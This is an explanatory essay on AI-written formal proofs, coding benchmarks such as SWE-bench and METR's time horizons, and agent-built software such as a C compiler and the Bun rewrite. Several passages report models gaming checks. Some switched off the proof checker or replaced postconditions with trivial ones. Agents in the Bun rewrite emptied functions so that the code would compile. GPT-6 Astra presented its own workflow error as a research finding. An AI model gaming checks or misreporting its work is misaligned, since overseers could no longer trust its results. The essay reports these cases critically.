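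When the team compared the C code with a detailed specification of how the kernel works, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use or automatic analysis. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Proofs also take a lot of work to maintain. One later change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but undermined assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, writes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that proofs take so much work partly because their length grows roughly with the square of the specification's length. If engineers could split a system into ten independent parts, each part would need about a hundredth of the original proof, and the total would fall to a tenth. But almost everything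 in a kernel is connected to everything else. Heiser did not expect anyone to verify a comparable system with much less effort "anytime soon".

### What AI has done to the cost

When Heiser wrote that, in April 2025, language models were getting good at small proofs. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof. The models usually had five attempts at each task, with the checker's error messages to guide them. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent. Most of the solvable tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. On an older set of Dafny tasks, which supplied the program and required only the proof, the best model's score had risen from 68 to 89 per cent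 in just over a year.

Proofs about real systems looked harder. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes a theorem from seL4 that human experts prove in three steps. Two reasoning models identified the theorem's source but failed to prove it after about a minute of reasoning.

Yet in February de Moura had already described a much larger success. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, had converted zlib, a widely used data-compression program, from C into Lean. It then proved that decompressing any compressed file under a gigabyte returns the original data. Claude had little human guidance and no special training in proof. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the agents working on zlib could run the checker, read the errors and keep trying, while a model with one minute to think could not.

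The scale grew quickly in the autumn. In October Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). In November Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind's agents had written more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

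seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, works correctly. The proofs in both 2026 projects cover the compiled instructions themselves, so they do not need that assumption.

At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This overstates the labor saved, because people would surely write shorter proofs, and a security property is usually a much smaller claim than seL4's full account of what the kernel does. Heiser warns against comparing proofs by length for this reason. Even so, nobody was going to hire experts to verify 123 libraries by hand, so machines are already doing verification that people could not afford to do.

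Agents have also used the same tools to check proofs in pure mathematics, which shows how long a chain of reasoning they can now sustain. The *classification of finite simple groups* is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that Lean had checked in full. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Han Yangmei (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people had taken six years to put one early part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, into checkable form.

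But the agents had a great advantage over anyone verifying the clinic's program, because mathematicians had already written down what to prove and, mostly, how to prove it.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Nobody will ever read 43 million lines of Lean. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs of programs would fail because nobody would read them. They pointed out that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work, and that many published proofs turn out to be wrong along the way. They thought proofs of programs were too long and dull to get this scrutiny, and that a computer's announcement that a program was "verified" would be a poor substitute. They also objected that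 real programs change constantly, and that a specification for a real system is about as long and intricate as the system.

The usual reply to the first objection is that tedium does not affect a checker. People need to trust only the checker, which is small enough for many experts to examine. Klein and colleagues thought that anyone who doubted their checker could write an independent one in a few hundred lines.

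Axiom's work is a good test of this reply, because few proofs have been through as much of the social process as the classification. Putting the proof into Lean exposed a long list of published errors that decades of expert reading had missed. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument and took a different route. But the classification itself was true, and the mathematicians had been right to believe it.

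A checker can still mislead people who do not look at what it has checked. Models sometimes cheat, and Bursuc and colleagues had to stop them from switching the checker off with a false assumption or replacing a postcondition with one that is always true. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone can rely on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done them systematically. Lean's own checker had also contained a bug that undermined its guarantee, which is a reason to use several checkers.

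These problems seem manageable. A reader can skip the millions of lines of proof but still has to read the statement at the end and the definitions it uses. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's objection about maintenance is also weaker if agents can redo a proof overnight. Their point about specifications has held up better.

### When the specification is wrong

Specifying even a simple function is harder than it looks. Heiser uses the example of sorting a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the result has the same length as the original and is in increasing order, a function that ignores the numbers it is given and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the result to come from the original list would still allow a function to turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to appear equally often in both lists. Among the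 successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, roughly 9 per cent satisfied a specification that was too weak, and another 15 per cent involved a poor translation from one language to another.

The main zlib theorem has a similar gap. On its own, it would also be true of a compression program that left every file unchanged. Other theorems and the library's existing tests rule out such a program, but someone had to think of including them.

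The converted zlib also shows that bugs can remain outside the part of a program that has been proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent tested it on more than 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, which is remarkable for a program of this kind, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a 156-byte file could crash it. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on and that is assumed to be correct in every proof.

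Attempting a proof can improve the specification. In the first stage of the seL4 work, the team made about 300 changes to their general specification and 200 to the detailed one, and about half of these fixed real mistakes. De Moura expects the same with AI. A designer would state a property, a model would make it precise, and a failed proof would show that something in it was wrong. But a proof compares one formal text with another, so it will miss a mistake that appears in both.

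A machine can also translate an informal statement into a formal one, though not yet reliably. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) reports that an agent faithfully translated about 57 to 62 per cent of the problems in a benchmark of theoretical computer science. The rate will probably improve, since the agent works from a written original and experts can mark its translations.

The clinic has no such original, because nobody wrote down the rule about urgent slots. De Moura notes that some specifications, such as those for a voting system or a medical device, also involve values, so someone has to decide what "correct" means before anyone can prove a program correct. For the clinic, it may be enough to show the receptionist a day's bookings and ask what is wrong with them.

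## Tests of coding ability and how well they predict real work

Hardly any working program has a formal specification, so researchers usually judge AI programmers more simply, by giving them tasks and running tests on the results. Scores have risen very fast, but it is less clear how well a high score predicts success in a real job.

### How an automatic test works

The best-known of these tests, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Its makers, a group led from Princeton University, searched 12 open-source Python projects for pull requests that had dealt with a reported problem, usually a bug, and had also added tests for the repair. They turned 2,294 of them into tasks, which all work the same way:

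1. The AI system gets the original report and the whole program as it stood just before the repair.
2. It changes the program without seeing the tests that came with the human repair.
3. A script runs those hidden tests, which fail on the old program and pass on the one that people repaired. It also runs tests that the old program passed, in case the change has broken something else.
4. The system solves the task if every test passes.

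If SWE-bench included the clinic's booking system, one task might start from a complaint that two patients had turned up for the same 9:30 slot. A hidden test would send two booking requests at the same moment, and any repair that prevented the double booking would pass, even if it looked nothing like the human one. The problem with the urgent slots could not become a task until somebody had noticed, reported and fixed it.

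In 2023 the best model solved about 2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench. The benchmark's successor, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. By August 2025 the best score on it was about 75 per cent, according to a reader's reply in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running set of notes on AI progress.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Some of the hidden tests checked for details that the bug report never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. The human-written fixes were also public, and models had seen some of them in training. The first fault makes scores too low and the second makes them too high, so it was hard to tell what a higher score meant near the top of the range. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks, some of them from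 companies' private code.

Because individual tests stop being useful in this way, the research institute Epoch AI combines several into an index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a software engineering score of 167 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 164. On Epoch AI's general scale, GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, scores 150. These scores rank the models, but the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't show how much more of a programmer's work the newer model can do.

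### Repairs that pass the tests but not the review

A project's *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes it accepts, want code that is readable and follows the project's conventions, as well as passing the tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written solutions. The solutions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

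The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Their objections included poor code quality and broken conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They also rejected about a third of the human repairs that their projects had already accepted, but METR had allowed for this in its estimate of about half. If the same proportion held for a model that passes the tests on 75 per cent of tasks, maintainers would accept its work on fewer than four tasks in ten.

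The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. All five models were also at least a year old by the end of 2026, and developers can train models to write more readable code. The study shows that a passing score can overstate useful work by a factor of two, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

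METR's *time horizon* replaces the percentage score with human working time, a unit that people understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 per cent horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

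METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests AI agents. METR collects over a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. METR uses estimates for the remaining tasks. The AI agent tries every task six times, and software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating.

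The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success, *p*, from the task's length, *t*:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, since a task of length *h* gives p = 1/2. The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is a *logistic curve* in the logarithm of task length, because the formula can also be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (ln h − ln t).

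Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by the same amount.

GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo noted when METR published the figures. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.81.

For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, the curve then predicts

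p = 1 / (1 + (480/137)^0.81) ≈ 0.26,

or about one success in four. Extending the curve the other way gives a 99 per cent horizon of roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. But the calculation shows how far a system with a horizon of two hours can be from one that a clinic could leave unsupervised for two hours.

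On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task. Someone who knew in advance which tasks it would always complete could hand those over and keep the others.

The logistic curve is only an approximation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon falls in that 2-to-30-minute range, so the slope in the example above is too imprecise to justify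 two decimal places.

### What METR found in 2026

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. In January 2026 it introduced a suite with more long tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, and most results fell within the old margins of error. But the estimated growth rate rose to a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

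The new suite was soon too easy as well. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were more often guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

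Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. They added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but according to the full title, they "are getting harder to measure".

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to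 47 per cent, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

The November update also included tasks that a script cannot score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Designing an evaluation resembles software design more than fixing a bug does, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and whether the answer would be useful. METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

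The models were still improving at this work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than actual usefulness, because otherwise the two findings would contradict each other.

A test by researchers at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, and kept 92 pairs with a fairly clear favourite. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The modest human figure is part of the difficulty, because if experts often disagree about what is good, it is hard to train a machine on their answers or to know when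 it has overtaken them.

Models probably do better at coding than at judgement partly because of how developers train them. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This is simplest when a program can check the result, as with code run against a hidden test or the answer to a mathematical problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, at about the time developers adopted this kind of training more widely. Models that reason before answering improved two to three times as fast as the others. A fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it was based on less data.

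### How agents do on real work

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, coding agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that its researchers delegated to them without further help, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Inference code has to be correct and very fast, and writing it is closer to the core of software engineering than watching a training run is.

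In September OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern". An earlier report in the same series, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition and still fail more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon, because it only has to complete some of the longer ones. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

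Epoch AI ran a similar test on a small scale. It gave six models 11 tasks that its employees normally do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the models against the standards it applies to employees. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

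Epoch AI would have rejected all of those pieces of work or sent them back for revision, so meeting 65 per cent of the requirements did not mean completing 65 per cent of the job. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. It had made a workflow error and failed to catch it, but a script that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed the work.

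Hong and colleagues also had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step. The remaining tasks were still too hard for the next generation of models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these models, nor any of four others, met the standard for an employee.

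Most of this work was not programming, and in October the models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. The trial is therefore weak evidence of whether agents can repair bugs. It is more relevant to design, where people also have to work out what someone wants from a few examples and notice when a plausible result makes no sense.

### The dispute over the size of the gap

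The writer Ramez Naam thinks that figures like OpenAI's undermine the best-known forecasts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two kinds of 80 per cent horizon. Naam calculated the first by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's general benchmark index into expected METR horizons, and the second from success rates that OpenAI and Google had published for work inside the companies.

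For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. For the most capable models available on 1 September, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters' trend lines predicted, so the gap was widening.

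The results are better at a 50 per cent success rate. If agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50 per cent horizon must be near two hours. GPT-5 had about the same horizon on METR's tasks in August 2025. By this measure, agents in late 2026 did as well on OpenAI's real work as agents had done on tidy test problems about 15 months earlier.

Naam's finding therefore seems to be mostly about reliability. Agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon, but still failed too often on short ones.

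The two horizons may not measure the same thing. Naam's benchmark figures were converted from another index rather than measured directly, and METR's own estimates were unreliable in that range. The human hours may also differ. METR times people who have never seen the project, and compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might finish one of METR's two-hour tasks much faster. If OpenAI counts the hours of its experienced staff, its two-hour tasks are harder than METR's, and part of the gap comes from measuring hours differently.

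Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, such as analysing data that nobody kept or speeding up a program beyond what the hardware allows. Most of METR's tasks, by contrast, have been completed by at least one person. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80 per cent horizon. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80 per cent of them.

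If one task in ten is impossible, fitting the logistic curve to OpenAI's two figures (80 per cent at 12 minutes and 46 per cent at about three hours) gives an 80 per cent horizon of roughly 30 minutes on the tasks that can be done. If 15 per cent are impossible, the horizon is about 50 minutes. A 50-minute horizon would cut Naam's factor of 33 to around eight, which is still a big gap. Impossible tasks also don't explain why the real horizon grew slowly, unless they were becoming more common.

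Changes in what people delegate could explain that. As agents improve, researchers are likely to trust them with harder work than they would have handed over in the spring. Success on tasks of a given length would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The choice of tasks can also make agents look more capable than they are, if people keep back tasks they expect the agents to fail. To find out which effect is larger, OpenAI would have to give agents a random sample of its researchers' work, including tasks nobody would normally delegate.

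Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam could not test this, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Results from public models give little support for a large lead. Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's software engineering index, and the two tied on its measure of real work. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead.

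Even after generous allowances, agents seem to do much worse on real work than their benchmark horizons suggest. METR never claimed otherwise. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, described the link between rising capabilities and real-world impact as unclear. METR also found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of letting a script score it. Naam's criticism applies to people who read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an employee's work.

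### What tests can show about 2076

SWE-bench went from a hard test to an obsolete one in less than three years, so the failures of late 2026, such as the useless evaluations and the misread pilot experiment, are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in fifty years.

The successes are stronger evidence, but only about the kind of work tested. Machines can already repair many reported bugs in existing programs, which is part of error-catching. For the forecast to come true, they must also find unreported bugs and decide what a program should do. Rapid improvement on automatically scored tasks is only indirect evidence about those abilities, since developers can train models directly on such tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

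Time horizons cannot measure progress as far as 2076. Thirteen more doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would bring the horizon to about 98,000 hours, which is longer than most people's working lives. METR could not time anyone on a task that long, and it takes an organisation to complete a project that large, so a horizon in hours of one person's time would no longer mean much. Real-work trials like Epoch AI's avoid this problem because they test whether the result is good enough to replace an employee's. But they are slow and expensive, and they depend on the markers' judgement.

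Most of these tests also assume that the programmer is given all the necessary information, which limits what they can show about design. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and machines, and everything needed for success is in the instructions or the files. The clinic's rule about urgent slots is in neither. A test of whether an agent could design that booking system would have to leave the rule out and have a receptionist available for the agent to ask.

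## Evidence on designing software and workflows

Design is harder to score than coding, because most design problems have many acceptable answers and a bad answer may take months to cause trouble. Suppose the clinic's programmers need to enforce a rule that patients can book only with their own doctor. They could put the rule in the calendar or in the web page, and either version would pass every test on opening day. In the spring, the manager buys a second program so that the receptionist can book for patients who phone. A rule in the calendar already covers the new program, but a rule in the web page has to be copied into it, and eventually someone will change one copy and forget the other.

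Researchers have tried to score design anyway. As with coding, AI has so far done best on tasks whose results a machine can check most completely.

### Automated search for workflows

Workflows for AI agents are among the easiest designs to score, because researchers can run them on a few hundred questions with known answers and count how many each gets right. A simple workflow for mathematics questions has a model answer each question five times and takes the most common answer. A more elaborate one has a second model criticise the first model's answer.

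*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS for short, turned this into a search:

1. People supply an archive of simple workflows, each with its score.
2. A language model reads the archive, describes an idea for a new workflow and writes it as a program.
3. The model goes over its design twice to make sure that it is new.
4. The program runs on sample questions. If it crashes, the model repairs it, up to five times.
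5. The workflow and its score join the archive, and the search goes back to step 2.

The workflows it found beat the best hand-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading comprehension test and by 14.4 points on mathematics questions in several languages.

AFlow, which Jiayi Zhang, Jinyu Xiang and colleagues published two months later, arranges workflows in a tree. Each branch is a small change to an earlier workflow, and the search tries more changes to branches that have scored well. On six tests of coding, mathematics and question answering, AFlow did 5.7 per cent better on average than hand-made workflows and 19.5 per cent better than earlier automatic methods. This implies that the earlier automatic methods did worse than the hand-made workflows, so ADAS's advantage did not carry over to these tests.

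The search can also cost more than it saves. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that showing the model all its previous designs, as ADAS does, worked worse than showing it none. Automatic design was cheaper overall than a hand-made workflow for only two sets of questions, and only if the resulting workflow handled more than 15,000 questions. A business could easily reach that number, since a clinic with four doctors might make 15,000 appointments in a year.

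Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies a similar loop to algorithms. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Language models propose changes, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Later that year Cheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used this kind of search on problems from computer systems research. For the problem of sharing work evenly among processors, the search found an algorithm that ran five times as fast as the best human design they knew of.

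GitHub's Copilot Fusion, which picks a model for each step of a task, scored 71.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of agents that work by typing commands. The best single models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, scored 65.8 per cent. Both figures come from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which also lists results from other tests. GitHub's staff designed the selection system, so Copilot Fusion made only some of the workflow decisions.

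All these searches need a score that a computer can calculate repeatedly, and they will favor designs that raise the score at the expense of whatever it leaves out. If the clinic judged reminder workflows only by the number of missed appointments, the winning workflow might text every patient six times a day.

### Whole programs built by agents

Building a whole program involves thousands of design decisions, and in 2026 agents built programs that would take people months. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can translate the Linux kernel for three processor families and passes 99 per cent of most standard compiler test suites.

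Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, supplied the goal, a few design decisions and many testing tools. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel, and gave Claude's compiler only a random selection of files. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in those files, so the agents could work on different bugs. Carlini spent more effort on arrangements like this than on anything else, so a person did most of the workflow design.

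The compiler produced slower code than GCC did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also had to call GCC for one stage of starting Linux on a PC. Near the end, new features and repairs often broke things that already worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining problems but did not fully succeed.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the source code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he judged it a competent textbook design, like one a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. The parts fitted together, but he found nothing new, and some choices seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C programs in general. He concluded that models stay close to what people have already written, while progress in compilers has come from new abstractions.

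The lack of novelty matters less for the forecast than designing for the tests does, because most human designs are not novel either, and the clinic would be happy with a competent textbook booking system. A program designed for the tests may work only on the cases somebody thought to test, which is the fault that good design should prevent.

In January, Cursor, which makes a code editor, had tried a larger project. Its agents worked on a web browser for a week without human help, and its chief executive announced that the result "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Planning agents created tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judging agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens.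 The browser showed Google's home page mostly correctly, but the buttons had no styling and a huge plus sign appeared beside one of them (Conffab, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a repost of Willison's notes). The web's standards are public, as are large collections of tests for them, so Cursor's agents did not have to decide what a browser should do.

The best result came from a project that needed the least new design. Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, has over 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and its developers kept finding crashes and leaks caused by releasing memory twice or not at all. Rust, another language, rules out many of these mistakes before a program runs. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate the whole program to Rust. Sumner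 (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that about 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days and added just over a million lines, at a cost of about $165,000.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed a year. Even that may be optimistic, because people usually keep adding features to the old version while they write the new one. A rewrite expected to take nine months can take more than two years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*.

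The agents had the complete original to copy, and they could check their work with tests that make over a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner also decided to keep the old architecture and spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. In the basic workflow, one agent wrote code, two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's work. Later, when their task was to get every part to compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed each time and had Claude rewrite the instructions.

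The new version passed every test and fixed 128 bugs, but it introduced 19 others, which the team has since repaired. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs this kind of check, but Rust omits its nearest equivalent from the released program, which in this case also removed a step the program needed. An outsider complained the day after the merge that the code failed basic checks for unsafe uses of memory, according to *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior* (2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and so has a reason to present the project well. But Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices, and found the Rust version inside it.

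A sceptic could say that translation is easy when there is an original to check against. Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this understates the result, because AI can produce very complex software whenever people can build a way to verify it. Both are right, but a way to verify complex software is hard to build. Bun already had one because programmers had spent five years building the program and its tests.

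In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must reproduce a finished program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the program and gets its documentation and some sample tests. Its own version must produce exactly the same output. This requires more design than a task that supplies the source code, because the agent must work out a structure for the whole program. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising the answers.

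Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an unaided engineer would take between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which does not count as a solution under Epoch AI's rules. Mantell and Stewart reported that Opus 4.7 led Epoch AI's benchmark in June with 56 per cent. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex programs. The models had probably seen many of the original programs in training, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the results, since models also rebuilt programs that they showed no sign of having memorised. Epoch AI did not score how well the code was organised.

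Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games have an even stricter check, which is whether a function compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. Chris Lewis, who was rebuilding the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*, wrote in December 2025 that using Claude had brought more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. Code that matches perfectly can still be hard to understand, because compiling removes the comments and names that the original programmers wrote.

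Agents can also build simpler programs without an original to work from. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* tests whether models can build web applications from scratch. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.5 per cent on it in December 2026, and each application cost about $22 and took about 41 minutes. The clinic's booking system is roughly this kind of program.

In all these cases, though, somebody had already decided what the program should do. Jason Gorman, quoted in Willison (2025), considers deciding this the hard part of programming, as Brooks did. Still, copying existing programs meets much of the demand for software. Thousands of clinics already take bookings online, and an agent that could study one of their systems would only need to find out how a new client's clinic differs.

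### What happens when requirements change

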